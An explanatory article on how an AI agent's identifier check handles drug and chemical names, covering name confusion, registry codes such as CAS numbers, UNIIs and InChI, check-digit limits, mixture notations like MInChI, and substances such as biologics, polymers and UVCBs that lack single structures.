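# Substances without usable canonical identifiers: what an AI agent's identity check can do with mixtures, biologics, polymers and new compounds

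## What does checking a substance against an identifier protect against?

An identifier check is meant to prevent name confusion, the error of taking one substance for another because their names look or sound alike. It is a safeguard for AI agents, which are language models that can use software tools and carry out tasks such as placing an order or updating a medication record. When an agent encounters the name of a drug or chemical, it looks the name up in a registry, confirms that the entry describes the intended substance, and then uses the entry's code or structure instead of the name.

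Name confusion is an old problem in medicine. Citalopram (brand name Celexa) is an antidepressant, and escitalopram (Lexapro) treats anxiety and depression. The medical news site MDedge highlighted this pair among more than 80 that the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US patient-safety organisation, had newly added to its list of confusable names. Because doctors prescribe both drugs for depression, a pharmacist who checks only whether the drug suits the diagnosis will not notice a swap. ISMP's *List of Confused Drug Names* (2024) includes safeguards such as writing the brand name, the generic name and the medicine's purpose on the prescription. The brand name and the purpose each give the reader something to check the generic name against, and for this pair the brand name is more useful.

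### Name confusion in language models

Readers can often guess a drug's class from its name, because the World Health Organization standardises many of the endings. For example, "-cillin" marks a penicillin-type antibiotic. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how far language models rely on those endings. They gave ten models real drug names, invented names such as "dimicillin", which joins a meaningless stem to a real ending, and complete nonsense words such as "dimiglimto". The models treated the invented names as real drugs more often than they did the nonsense words, and assigned them the properties of the class that the ending marks. In the multiple-choice version of the test, the larger models did this more than the small ones.

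The same team then asked where a model's response to a real drug name comes from. For each of 653 drugs they replaced the stem, the ending or both with invented letters, and recorded the probability *p* that the model gave to the answer treating the name as that drug. Their affix score is the average, over ten sets of invented variants, of

(*p* with the real ending only − *p* with nothing real) ÷ (*p* with the real name − *p* with nothing real).

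A score of 1 means that the ending alone produces the whole effect of the name. On OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, the ending dominated for 120 of the 653 drugs in multiple-choice questions and for 80 in open-ended ones. For 384 and 334 drugs respectively, the model's response to the real name was not reliably different from its response to nonsense. *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), from Ai2, which develops the OLMo models, also reports that dependence on the ending was greater for drugs that were rare in the training text.

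Antazoline, an antihistamine, was one of the drugs with a high affix score. Its score of 2.27 means that invented "-azoline" names moved the model further towards "yes, a real treatment" than antazoline itself did. When asked about antazoline in free text, the model described the mechanisms of naphazoline, a decongestant. It confused two real drugs with similar names, but this is one of a handful of illustrative cases, which don't show how often such confusion happens. The closest figure is for invented drugs. Among 70 answers that accepted an invented drug as real, about 79% contained facts traceable to some real drug. The scoring requires a model's internal probabilities, so Mo and colleagues could apply it only to open models, and their main results come from three models with about seven billion parameters each.

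The models' explanations seldom mentioned the shortcut, which is probably what matters most for an agent's designer. When the team asked three models to explain their choices for 70 invented names, the medical model Meditron picked the definition that fitted the ending in 40 cases without mentioning the ending, and mentioned the ending in only two others. Reading the agent's explanation is therefore a poor way to catch the error, and a comparison with an outside record looks more promising.

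### The steps of the check

The agent works in five steps, each of which can fail in a different way. It extracts the name from the request, looks the name up, retrieves the record, compares the record with the request, and acts on the identifier.

Extraction is mostly reliable. *Leveraging FDA Labeling Documents and Large Language Model to Enhance Annotation* describes a search tool whose language model recognised 2,037 of 2,141 trade names of US prescription drugs (95.14%). In 189 of those successes, the model queried the database with an equivalent name instead of the one given, for example "risedronate sodium" for Atelvia. It converted Actonel, another brand, to the same generic name. This is harmless when the task is to find side effects of risedronate, but an agent with an order for one particular brand would lose the distinction between Atelvia and Actonel before it checked the registry.

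Lookup depends on what the registry holds and on how strictly the software matches text. *MixRx* (2026), a study of drug-interaction prediction, tested a plain look-up table on untidy input. The table resolved every synonym present in PubChem, the US National Institutes of Health's public chemical database, and none that was absent. Exact matching recovered no misspelled names, while accepting a partial match recovered 20%. In *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lu, McConeghy and colleagues (2026) found the misspelling "Zorfan" for Zofran in a database of nursing-home records. Looser matching would resolve some misspellings, but it can also return a real identifier for the wrong substance. The MixRx figures do not measure how often that happens.

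A failed lookup is also hard to interpret, because the name may contain a typing error or may be correct but missing from the registry. Lu and colleagues built detectors to tell these cases apart, and the best one reached an F1 score of 0.696 on nursing-home drug names outside the training vocabulary. F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of errors found, and a perfect score is 1. Judging by this result, an agent that silently "corrects" every unknown name to the nearest known one would be wrong fairly often. For "dimicillin", however, finding nothing is the correct result.

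A successful lookup gives the agent a record with a preferred name, synonyms, codes and usually a structure, but a matching name doesn't prove that the substance is the one the record describes. PubChem's *Estradiol* (2004) is the record for the hormone 17β-estradiol, yet its synonyms include "estradiol valerate", a different compound made from estradiol, and "Estradiol 17 alpha", a variant with the mirror-image arrangement at one carbon atom that the same page describes as relatively inactive. Software that treated any listed synonym as proof of identity would accept both as 17β-estradiol.

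So the comparison has to cover more than the name. If the request gives a formula, a salt form, a brand, a purpose or a dose, the agent can compare each with the record and stop at a mismatch. Leaving this entirely to the model's judgement would be unwise. *When helpfulness backfires*, a 2025 study that used 550 drugs with matched brand and generic names, found that language models do not reliably resist illogical requests, even when they have the knowledge to recognise the flaw. The study did not test identifier checks, but it suggests that ordinary program code should make every comparison it can and be able to block the action.

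Last, the agent passes the identifier on in an order, a database query or a message to another agent, so no later step requires interpreting the name again.

### Assigned and computed identifiers

An assigned identifier doesn't exist until a registry enters the substance and issues one. A computed identifier needs no registration, because a program calculates it from the structure. Aspirin has both kinds. CAS, the Chemical Abstracts Service, gives its assigned registry number, and Fisher Scientific's *CAS RN 50-78-2* also lists its PubChem number, which is assigned too. The supplier Sigma-Aldrich lists its computed identifiers, which are the InChIKey and the structure strings, lines of text that encode a molecule's atoms and bonds.

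| Identifier | Kind | Aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| CAS Registry Number | assigned | `50-78-2` |
| PubChem CID | assigned | `2244` |
| SMILES | computed | `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(O)=O` |
| InChI (shortened at the dots) | computed | `1S/C9H8O4/c1-6(10)13-8-…/h2-5H,…` |
| InChIKey | computed | `BSYNRYMUTXBXSQ-UHFFFAOYSA-N` |

Two further assigned codes are used for medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration's substance registry gives each ingredient a UNII. ChemicalBook's *β-Estradiol* lists estradiol's as 4TI98Z838E. RxNorm, from the US National Library of Medicine, standardises the names of generic and branded clinical drugs and links them to the vocabularies that pharmacy systems use. Its codes suit a prescription better than a chemical order because the prescriber may care about a brand or strength that the molecule's number leaves out.

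CAS numbers are serial numbers that carry no information about structure, according to LIMSWiki's *CAS Registry Number*. They can also change. The main form of the insecticide DDT has a current number, 50-29-3, and a deleted one, 1081843-15-3, that still circulates in databases and publications (Baskaran, Chirsir and colleagues, 2025, *Reporting Chemical Data in the Environmental Sciences*). A check that compared only the two numbers would report the same compound as two substances.

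SMILES is the easiest of the computed forms to read. Letters stand for atoms, `=` for a double bond, brackets for a side branch, and a repeated digit for the two atoms that close a ring; most hydrogens are left out. Aspirin's string starts at a methyl group, goes through an ester to the benzene ring, and ends at the carboxylic acid. A chemist could also start from the acid and write `OC(=O)c1ccccc1OC(C)=O`, which describes the same molecule. Fisher Scientific prints a third version, `CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(O)=O`, which spells out the ring's double bonds. A plain text comparison would treat these three strings as different substances. Software can apply a rule that always picks one version, but toolkits use different rules.

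InChI, developed by the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), removes that freedom by numbering the atoms according to fixed rules, so one structure yields one standard InChI. Slashes separate its layers. Aspirin's standard InChI contains the version (`1S`, where S marks the standard form), the formula, the connections between numbered atoms, and the positions of the hydrogens. Further layers record stereochemistry, the arrangement of atoms in space, where needed.

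InChI strings grow long for large molecules, and some databases cut them off. The InChIKey is a fixed-length substitute, a hash of the string with 27 characters in hyphen-separated blocks of 14, 10 and 1. The first block represents the molecular skeleton and the second mainly the stereochemistry. No program can reverse the hash. Baskaran and colleagues point out that someone who has only the key needs a database containing it to recover the structure, so a key alone is of little use for a new molecule.

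### What the check digit catches

Every CAS number ends in a check digit, and an agent can test that digit without consulting anything. Wambaugh, in *Test the check digit of a CAS number to confirm validity*, documents a small program for the purpose. Starting from the digit just before the check digit and moving left, multiply the digits by 1, 2, 3 and so on, then add the products. The last digit of the sum must equal the check digit. For aspirin, 50-78-2:

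8×1 + 7×2 + 0×3 + 5×4 = 42, which ends in 2.

Now mistype the 7 as a 2. The number becomes 50-28-2, and the sum is

8×1 + 2×2 + 0×3 + 5×4 = 32, which also ends in 2.

The altered number, 50-28-2, passes. PubChem gives it as the CAS number of estradiol, so the order is now for a sex hormone instead of a painkiller.

The wrong digit differs from the right one by 5 and has a weight of 2, so the sum changes by 10 and its last digit stays the same. In general, an error of size *d* at weight *w* goes undetected whenever *w* × *d* is a multiple of 10. The test detects every single-digit error at weights 1, 3, 7 and 9, but it misses errors of 5 at even weights and all even errors at weight 5. It also detects any swap of two different adjacent digits among those before the check digit, because the swap changes the sum by the difference between them.

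A format test is still worth running because it can catch corrupted numbers. For example, spreadsheet software can turn dichloromethane's CAS number, 75-09-2, into a date in September 1975, which the test would reject. But a format test can't detect a valid number attached to the wrong substance. The consecutive CAS numbers 50-27-1, 50-28-2 and 50-29-3 are all valid, and they belong to the hormones estriol and estradiol and to DDT, respectively.

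An agent that wanted aspirin but retrieved the record for 50-28-2 would find the name estradiol, the formula C18H24O2 and a molecular weight of 272.4, whereas aspirin has the formula C9H8O4 and a molecular weight of 180.16. Any one of these differences is enough to stop the order, provided that the agent compares the record with the request. The order would pass a check that confirms only that the code is well formed or that it exists.

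### One substance, one record

An identifier check assumes that every substance has one record, and that the record distinguishes it from anything it must not be confused with in the task. These assumptions hold for aspirin but not for chemistry as a whole, as the people who built the identifiers knew. *Identifiers*, a 2009 essay by a chemist who had served on the InChI working group, argues that the InChI approach is useful only where a compound and its table of atomic connections correspond one to one. By the essay's estimate, that is roughly true of millions of compounds, but sodium chloride has no such table and glucose has several.

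Baskaran and colleagues distinguish a compound, which is a single molecular entity, from a substance, which may also be a mixture, a polymer or a material of unknown or variable composition. A name can refer to either without showing which. For example, an agent can't tell from the name alone that "montmorillonite" is a clay whose metal content varies from sample to sample, not a single molecule.

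## In what ways can a substance lack a usable identifier?

An identifier is usable for an agent's check if it meets four conditions:

1. It exists. Either a registry has issued it or a program can calculate it.
2. The agent can reach it, starting from the name in the request and using the databases open to it.
3. It separates the intended substance from every other substance that would be wrong for the task.
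4. It leads to a record that the requester can read and compare with what they meant.

How finely an identifier must distinguish between substances depends on the task. Baskaran and colleagues give the example of PFOS, an industrial pollutant that often comes as a potassium or lithium salt. The salt dissociates in water, so a chemist who measures PFOS in a river needs only the identifier of the dissolved ion. A toxicologist who weighs out the solid needs the identifier of the specific salt, because the salts have different molecular weights, which affect the calculated concentration.

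### Five kinds of failure

The simplest failure is a missing entry. Databases often give each PFOS salt its own identifier, but they don't cover every counterion, so an uncommon salt may have no entry. A program can still calculate an InChI for that salt because it has a definite structure. A plant extract has no definite structure and usually has no identifier of any kind until someone registers it.

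When a UNII is not in the US Food and Drug Administration's public search service, the page shows a notice that the code does not exist, an address for requesting a new one, and a list of similar results. An agent that took the top result from that list would replace a correct "not found" with a real identifier for the wrong substance.

Sometimes a substance has a database entry, but a search for its name doesn't find it. Baskaran and colleagues looked for 6-OH BDE-68, a brominated compound whose properties another team had published. PubChem had an entry for it (CID 101542767), but didn't list the published name as a synonym. Someone has to notice a shorthand name like this and add it by hand, which may never happen. Better-known compounds have a milder form of the problem. The 209 polychlorinated biphenyls go by several naming systems, and an exact text search can fail because the database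 has a space where the request has a hyphen. The agent can't tell from an empty result whether the entry is missing or the search missed it. If it can get the structure from the paper that used the name, a structure search may find the entry.

A coarse identifier is valid but covers several substances whose differences matter for the task. The flame retardant hexabromocyclododecane (HBCD) has the CAS number 25637-99-4. The name specifies six bromine atoms on a ring of 12 carbons but not their positions, which leaves 77 possible structures if each bromine sits on a different carbon. Environmental regulators usually mean one of these, 1,2,5,6,9,10-hexabromocyclododecane. It has 16 stereoisomers, which have the same connections between atoms but different arrangements in space. Stereoisomers can differ in their effects. Baskaran and colleagues cite a toxicity study of 6PPD-quinone, a pollutant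 from tyres, in which one mirror-image form was more toxic than both the other form and an equal mixture of the two.

A coarse identifier is harder to notice than an empty search, because the name matches and the code is genuine.

One name can also refer to two different substances. *Global Substance Registration System* (Peryea, Southall and colleagues, 2020) reports more than 1,000 such cases in GSRS, the database that generates UNIIs. "Lime" is both calcium oxide and a citrus fruit, and "lobelia" can mean a whole plant or only its leaf. "Azithromycin", an antibiotic, can mean the anhydrous drug or its trihydrate, because US and foreign naming conventions treat water differently. The trihydrate contains three molecules of water for each molecule of the drug, so confusing the two forms would make any calculation by weight wrong. Most requesters would notice the wrong lime at once but could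 easily miss the wrong azithromycin.

Conversely, one substance can have several codes. In the same database, 4,296 substances had more than one registry number, and carnitine chloride had ten. The false mismatch between DDT's two CAS numbers could therefore occur with other substances too.

Finally, an identifier can exist but be hard to use because it is proprietary or retired. According to Baskaran and colleagues, the only authoritative source for many CAS numbers is SciFinder, a proprietary search tool, although the free site CAS Common Chemistry covers some of them. An agent without a subscription can copy a CAS number from a supplier's page but may be unable to confirm it, and the requester may be unable to confirm it either. A retired number, such as DDT's deleted CAS number copied from an old paper, was once correct, but a search for it will find the substance only if the database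 kept the number as a cross-reference. UNIIs should be more stable, because a UNII stays with its substance definition even when curators correct the record.

Computed identifiers also have some of these problems. Of the 73,122 chemicals in the release that Peryea and colleagues analysed, 5,617 had two or more InChIKeys, and 1,244 InChIKeys belonged to two or more substances. Some duplicate keys come from tautomers, forms of a molecule that differ mainly in the position of a hydrogen atom. The five tautomers of the weedkiller atrazine share one standard InChI, but some other compounds get a different key for each form. Substances can share a key when chemists know that a drug has a definite handedness but not which one, because its key may then be the same as that of the mixture of both forms. Peryea and colleagues regard such cases as outside the scope of InChI.

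### Compounds and substances

Many coarse identifiers come from treating a substance as a compound, which is a single molecular entity. Baskaran and colleagues use IUPAC's definition of a substance as matter of constant composition that chemists can characterise by the molecules, formula units and atoms in it. A compound can therefore be a substance, but a mixture of two mirror-image forms of a molecule is a substance and not a compound.

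The same goes for UVCBs (substances of unknown or variable composition, complex reaction products or biological materials). One example is technical chlordane, a commercial mixture of chlordane and related chemicals. An analysis identified 120 components in it, and no single structure describes them all. Poor naming also makes UVCBs hard to find in databases, according to *The Next Frontier of Environmental Unknowns*.

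If a molecule has stereoisomers, a structure drawing that doesn't specify the spatial arrangement of its atoms doesn't identify one compound. Baskaran and colleagues cite a recommendation to treat such a drawing as a mixture of the stereoisomers, but note that people often treat it as a single compound.

The meanings of "substance" and "compound" also vary between databases. In PubChem, a "substance" record is a description that a contributor deposited, and a "compound" record is a unique structure that PubChem extracted from such descriptions. An agent with a PubChem substance number therefore has one contributor's description, which may not correspond to a single compound.

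### How medicines regulators define a substance

Regulators can't limit themselves to compounds, because vaccines, antibodies and plant extracts are medicines too. Their shared rules are in ISO 11238, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization. According to its introduction, the edition in force, ISO's *Health informatics* (2018), defines a substance by what it is, not by how it is used or made. Where a molecular structure can't define the substance, other fixed properties do, such as the species and the part of the organism. The draft of a new edition, ISO's *Health informatics* (2026), on which voting closed in April 2026, has five types of single substance, plus mixtures.

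The FDA applies the standard in GSRS, which it developed with the US National Center for Advancing Translational Sciences (NCATS). NCATS's *Global Substance Registration System (GSRS) User Guide* (2021) describes a separate registration form for each type, with different defining details:

- A chemical is a single molecular entity that is not a protein, nucleic acid or polymer. Its record contains the structure and the status of its stereochemistry. Water of crystallisation counts, so the dihydrate and the heptahydrate of disodium hydrogen phosphate are two substances.
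- For a protein, the record gives the amino-acid sequence of each chain, the links between chains, the attached sugars and any other modifications. Brentuximab vedotin, an antibody with a toxin attached, has a record with four chains and a description of the toxin-bearing unit that replaces some of the antibody's cysteines.
- For a nucleic acid, the registrar enters the chains, the sugars and the linkages between them.
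- For a polymer, the form asks for the monomers and the repeating structural units.
- "Structurally diverse" covers materials from living things, which registrars define by the source organism, the part and the fraction. Live vaccines belong here. The record for one Ebola vaccine candidate names the parent virus and lists the changes to its genes.
- A mixture record lists the components. Each has a label for whether it must be present or only may be, as the field list *othersubstance reference* shows.

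The draft standard uses "mixture" more narrowly than everyday speech does, only for substances that come from the same isolation or synthesis. Gentamicin, an antibiotic with five closely related components, qualifies, but simethicone does not because manufacturers make it by combining dimethicone and silicon dioxide, which have separate origins. ISO classifies such combinations at a more detailed level, as "specified substances".

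### What the registry covers and what it leaves out

Many substances without a single structure have a UNII, because the FDA can issue one for any substance, "from an atom to an organism". In July 2020 the public database contained 116,636 definitions, of which 73,122 were for chemicals, leaving 43,514, more than a third, for other kinds of substance. Some definitions have no UNII, so there are fewer codes than definitions.

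The database has grown since then. *Public Substance Registration Using the Global Substance Registration System (GSRS)* (Welsch, 2024) reports more than 150,000 substances in the public data, and *rgsrs* (Zanettini, 2026), which describes a program for querying the registry, reports more than 170,000.

For some materials a UNII is also more precise than a CAS number. GSRS links the generic CAS number for polyethylene glycol, 25322-68-3, to 52 substances that differ in chain length and in how much the chains vary. An agent that converted any of the 52 UNIIs into the CAS number would lose that information.

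Software such as *rgsrs* can query the registry and convert a name into a UNII without an access key. According to the NCATS guide, users can also search by structure for chemicals and polymers, and by sequence for proteins and nucleic acids. Neither search applies to mixtures or structurally diverse materials, so the agent depends on names and codes for these substances, even though their names are often imprecise. Shepherd's purse, a common weed tested in a clinical trial, has 240 names in its record.

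The registry covers the ingredients of regulated products, which include foods, cosmetics and tobacco as well as medicines. It may well lack an industrial chemical or research compound that has never been part of such a product. Some records are also private. A diagram in Welsch's slides shows more than 200,000 substances in what appears to be the FDA's internal copy, compared with 150,000 in the public data, so a public search may return nothing for a substance that the FDA has already registered.

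Substance records also omit some information by design. They don't distinguish between grades or manufacturers, which ISO again leaves to specified substances. Small variations in a protein's sugar chains don't make it a new substance, although a change in the broad type of sugar pattern, such as human or avian, can. Two products with the same UNII may therefore differ in ways that matter to a pharmacist or purchasing department.

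Some UNIIs are deliberately broad. "Fish, unspecified" has the code 1PIO77PW2X, which is useful for recording a fish allergy but unsuitable for a list of ingredients, because producers must specify the fish they used.

The UNII is also not a worldwide code. FDA's *Substance Identification* states that no global substance identifier is available yet, and the European Medicines Agency runs its own compatible system. Under the ISO draft, a single organisation, such as the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, is expected to issue global codes. Until then, an agent that works across regions has to translate between codes, and each translation needs the same comparison of records as the original lookup.

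### The four conditions applied to each kind of substance

The entries below are inferences from the registries' rules and the cases above, not measured rates, and individual substances will differ.

| Kind of substance | Does an identifier exist? | Can the agent reach it? | Does it separate what matters? | Can the requester check the record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered small molecule | Yes, assigned and computed | Usually, by name or structure | Usually, but salts, hydrates and stereoisomers need care | Yes, by structure and formula |
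| Molecule in no registry | Computed only | Only from a structure | Usually | No, because there is no record |
| Protein drug | Often a UNII | By name or sequence | Not by manufacturer | Yes, by sequence and modifications |
| Nucleic acid drug | Often a UNII | By name or sequence | Not by manufacturer | Yes, by sequence and linkages |
| Polymer | Often a CAS number, a UNII or both | By name, sometimes by structure | A generic CAS number does not; a UNII may | Partly, by monomers and repeating units |
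| Plant, tissue or other natural material | Often a UNII if it is in a regulated product | By name or code only | Usually by species and part | Partly, by a description of the source |
| Mixture from one process, such as gentamicin | Often a UNII | By name or code only | Not if important components are optional | Partly, by a list of components |
| Industrial UVCB, such as technical chlordane | Sometimes | Often with difficulty | Often not | Partly, because some components may be unknown |
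| Class, such as "fish, unspecified" | Sometimes | By name or code only | No | Only as a class |

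## How are mixtures, formulations and natural extracts identified?

Chemists seldom handle a pure compound. A bottle from a supplier usually has a stated purity, many reagents come dissolved in a solvent, and a tablet contains fillers as well as the drug. Given the ingredients and their amounts, a program can build a description of the mixture from the ingredients' identifiers. Nobody knows the full composition of most plant extracts, so chemists identify an extract by the plant it came from and the process that produced it.

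### Mixtures of known composition

The simplest structure string for a mixture joins the SMILES of its components with dots. Ethanol is `CCO` and water is `O`, so `CCO.O` represents both a 5% and a 95% solution of ethanol in water. Yeghyan, Creton and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture‐Quantitative Structure–Property Relationship Approaches for Jet Fuel‐Component Blends*, point out that this notation omits the proportions. The dot is also ambiguous because it appears in salts. Sodium chloride is `[Na+].[Cl-]`, a single compound with a fixed one-to-one ratio, whereas ethanol and water mix in any ratio.

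Some databases describe a mixture by its components. *M2OR*, a database of odorants and the smell receptors they act on, identifies a mixture by a list of its components' InChIKeys, so two blends of the same odorants in different proportions have the same list. *CheMixHub* (2025), a collection of data for predicting the properties of mixtures, stores a SMILES and a mole fraction for each component. It excludes data points that lacked the information needed to calculate mole fractions.

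Proportions and solvents can decide whether a procedure is safe. *Capturing mixture composition* (Clark, McEwen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of osmium tetroxide, which suppliers sell as a nearly pure solid and as a dilute solution in water. Both are extremely toxic, but the instructions for storage and disposal differ. Another example is tert-butyllithium, which catches fire in air and comes dissolved in either heptane or pentane, which evaporates much more readily. An agent that searched a safety database with only the active ingredient's CAS number could retrieve the data sheet for the wrong product.

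Clark and colleagues designed a file format, Mixfile, to hold what these shortcuts leave out. For each component it records a name, a structure and a quantity, and a component can itself contain further components. The label "1-methylpiperidine 15% in methanol/water (1:2)" becomes a small tree:

```
mixture
 ├─ 1-methylpiperidine    15%
 └─ solvent
     ├─ methanol          1/3
     └─ water             2/3
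```

The paper prints the last two fractions the other way round, although the label most naturally means one part methanol to two parts water. Both versions are well formed, so software would accept either. An agent that receives a Mixfile therefore still has to compare it with the label.

The format allows incomplete information. A quantity can be a range or a minimum, such as "at least 97%", and a solvent listed without a quantity is assumed by convention to make up the remainder. If a component has no definite structure, the file can hold its name or a registry number instead.

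### Reading a Mixtures InChI

A program can condense a Mixfile into a single line of text, the Mixtures InChI or MInChI, which IUPAC is developing. MInChI is computed, so nobody has to register each new dilution. In its slides *Mixtures InChI* (2019), the InChI Trust, the charity that maintains InChI with IUPAC, cites the inconvenience of getting a CAS number for every variant of a mixture as a reason to use MInChI.

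After a version number, the string has three layers. The first contains the components' InChIs in alphabetical order, separated by `&`. The second starts with `n` and records how the components are nested. The third starts with `g` and records their concentrations. McEwen and Clark, in *Mixtures informatics for formulations and consumer products*, print the string for a solution of lithium diisopropylamide (LDA), a strong base used in organic synthesis. Its first layer lists tetrahydrofuran (THF), methylcyclopentane, hexane, 2-methylpentane, 3-methylpentane and LDA, in that order. THF's entry is `C4H8O/c1-2-4-5-3-1/h1-4H2`, its ordinary InChI without the prefix. LDA's entry starts with the formula `C6H14N.Li`. The dot joins the two ions of one compound and `&` separates ingredients, so the string avoids the ambiguity of dot-joined SMILES.

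The nesting layer is `n{6&{1&{3&2&4&5}}}`. Its numbers refer to positions in that list, and each pair of braces marks a group. Component 6 (LDA) is in a solvent made up of component 1 (THF) and a group of four hydrocarbons that chemists buy together as "hexanes".

The concentration layer follows the same order and has the same braces:

```
g{1mr0&{1vp0&{5:7pp1&1:2pp1&1:5pp0&1:5pp0}7vp0}}
```

Each entry consists of a number or range, a two-letter unit code and a power of ten. In Clark and colleagues' unit table, `mr` means moles per litre, `vp` a ratio and `pp` a percentage, so `5:7pp1` means 5 to 7 times 10¹ per cent, or 50–70%.

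| Ingredient | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| LDA | `1mr0` | 1 mol/L |
| THF | `1vp0` | 1 part of the solvent |
| Hexanes, as a group | `7vp0` | 7 parts of the solvent |
| Hexane | `5:7pp1` | 50–70% of the hexanes |
| Methylcyclopentane | `1:2pp1` | 10–20% of the hexanes |
| 2-Methylpentane | `1:5pp0` | 1–5% of the hexanes |
| 3-Methylpentane | `1:5pp0` | 1–5% of the hexanes |

The four hydrocarbon ranges add up to between 62% and 100%, so there may be other hydrocarbons that are not listed. This uncertainty affects only the hexanes group, so the LDA concentration can still be precise.

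### Comparing two mixtures

IUPAC warns on its project page for MInChI that two equivalent mixtures can have different MInChIs. For example, a chemist who pours hexanes from a bottle would record a nested group, while one who measures out the four hydrocarbons separately might record a flat list. MInChI is therefore a computed identifier but not a canonical one, and an agent that tested two strings for equality would report some equivalent mixtures as different.

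The agent can compare a mixture's components instead. Clark and colleagues describe two solutions of dimethylamine in different solvents, one at 90 g/L and the other at 1.9 to 2.1 mol/L. The formula C2H7N gives a molecular weight of about 45, so 90 g/L is about 2 mol/L. A short program can work this out from the strings and report that the solutions have the same active ingredient at the same concentration but different solvents. Whether the solvent matters depends on the task.

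Clark and colleagues also suggest finding a component by searching for the text of its InChI within the mixture's string. This can falsely match stereoisomers. Citalopram's InChI has no stereochemistry layer, and escitalopram's is the same text with that layer added at the end, so a search for citalopram would match a mixture that contains only escitalopram. To avoid this, the program should split the string at each `&` and compare whole components.

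A correct string can also be out of date. Organolithium solutions decay in storage, so chemists remeasure their concentration before use. A MInChI generated when the supplier filled the bottle gives the original concentration, so the agent also needs the latest measurement.

### How well tested is the format, and who uses it?

Clark and colleagues tested Mixfile on text from suppliers' catalogues and the inventories of collaborating organisations. Their program applied handwritten rules to each description. Some rules deleted superfluous words such as "solution", some picked out concentrations, and others split the text at words such as "in". The program then looked up each remaining name in a table or passed it to OPSIN, which converts chemical names into structures. This produced a public collection of several thousand mixtures.

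The team checked the matches individually and kept adding rules until they considered the collection large and representative enough. The collection shows that the format can hold common laboratory mixtures. However, the team did not report what share of the descriptions the program misread or could not read, so their work gives no error rate for an agent that converts labels automatically.

According to the paper, MInChI's formal release was expected in 2019. IUPAC's project page still marks the specification as a draft and describes a validation set of about 150 mixtures that has yet to be curated, but the latest talks listed there date from 2021, so the page may be out of date. Yeghyan and colleagues write that IUPAC "recommends" MInChI, which is hard to reconcile with its draft status. NFDI4Chem's *Next steps in InChI taken*, a report on a technical meeting in March 2026, listed mixtures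 among the priorities for upcoming development. In November 2026, the InChI Trust's *More about the InChI standard* announced a report on a further meeting, where participants discussed how to extend InChI to mixtures and formulations.

Some commercial software already handles mixtures. Collaborative Drug Discovery's *CDD Vault Update (January 2022)* announced support for them in its research database, but Clark and two of the three co-authors on the Mixfile paper worked for that company, so this is weak evidence of wider adoption. For now, an agent probably can't rely on finding a MInChI in a supplier's catalogue. It may have to build one from the label, which it could misread.

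### Medicines with the same ingredient

In some medicines, the arrangement of the ingredients matters as well as their amounts. The conventional injection of amphotericin B, a drug for severe fungal infections, combines the drug with a bile salt. In the liposomal form, sold as AmBisome, the drug sits in the walls of microscopic spheres made of fats, which makes it less toxic to the kidneys and allows higher doses.

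The usual dose of the liposomal form is 3 to 5 mg per kilogram of body weight a day, while the conventional form must not exceed 1.5 mg/kg. A 70 kg patient might correctly receive 350 mg of the liposomal drug. The same amount of the conventional drug would be more than three times the 105 mg maximum, and an overdose can stop the heart. The UK's National Patient Safety Agency warned hospitals about confusion between these forms in 2007, after two patients died.

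Checking the ingredient would not prevent this error, even though amphotericin B has a definite structure and a complete registry record. Both products contain the same molecule, so they share its UNII, CAS number and InChI. The cancer drug doxorubicin has the same problem, because it also comes in conventional and liposomal forms with different dosing schedules.

The agent needs a code for the product. An RxNorm clinical-drug code combines the ingredient, strength and dose form. Conventional and liposomal amphotericin B both come in 50 mg vials for injection, so the code can distinguish them only if it mentions the liposomes. RxNorm does this by naming liposomal amphotericin B separately. A record that said only "lipid formulation" would not distinguish the liposomal product from Abelcet, which contains the drug in a non-liposomal lipid complex.

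ISO's standards for medicines provide two further codes. The pharmaceutical product identifier combines substance, strength and dose form, much like RxNorm's clinical-drug code, and is meant to work across countries. The medicinal product identifier belongs to one authorised product in one jurisdiction. It is safer when the formulation matters, because it doesn't depend on how finely dose forms are classified.

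A MInChI could probably separate the conventional and liposomal forms too, since one contains a bile salt and the other contains fats. But it would not record whether the fats had formed liposomes, so a badly mixed batch of the same ingredients could have the same string.

These codes don't help if the prescription lists only "amphotericin B" and the agent picks the first product in the search results. The dose is an independent check. The US label for the conventional drug includes an instruction for staff to verify the product name and dose if the dose exceeds 1.5 mg/kg, and a program can apply that rule to every order.

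### Substances named by source and process

UVCBs, which include petroleum fractions, essential oils and many detergent ingredients, account for 20–40% of the chemicals registered in the European Union and the United States. *The Next Frontier of Environmental Unknowns* reports more than 70,000 UVCBs worldwide, although the inventory behind this figure counts UVCBs and polymers together.

Composition can't define these substances, partly because chemists often can't determine it in full. Many constituents have no commercially available reference sample. Composition also varies. The same refinery process can yield different mixtures from different crude oils, and the composition of chondroitin sulfate, which comes from animals, may depend on what the animals ate. If each composition counted as a separate substance, every batch might need its own registration. The US Environmental Protection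 Agency therefore states in *Chemical Substances of Unknown or Variable Composition, Complex Reaction Products* that unique structures and molecular formulas cannot represent UVCBs.

Regulators name them by their source and the process that produced them. Training slides from ECHA, the European Chemicals Agency, give the example "Lavender, *Lavandula hybrida*, ext.", where "ext." means extract. Treating that extract with an acetylating agent produces a different substance, named "Acetylation products of Lavender, *Lavandula hybrida*, ext." For a synthetic UVCB, the name lists the starting materials, as in "Reaction products of acetophenone and formaldehyde and cyclohexylamine and methanol and acetic acid". Names on the EPA's inventory follow a similar pattern. For example, "Distillates (petroleum), steam-cracked" gives the source, process and fraction.

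The name contains only part of the identity. ECHA asks registrants to put the ratio of starting materials, the solvent and the temperature in a separate description, and an agent that reads only the name would miss them. Some groups of substances have further rules:

- For petroleum products, the identity includes a boiling range and a range of carbon numbers.
- For mixtures of different chain lengths, "C12-18" and "C14-18" are different substances. "C12-18" covers any source, while "palm-kernel alkyl" covers natural sources only.
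- For enzymes, the main identifier is the reaction that the enzyme speeds up.

Chain-length names can reintroduce name confusion. "C12-18" and "C14-18" differ by one character, so software that tolerates typing errors in drug names could easily merge them.

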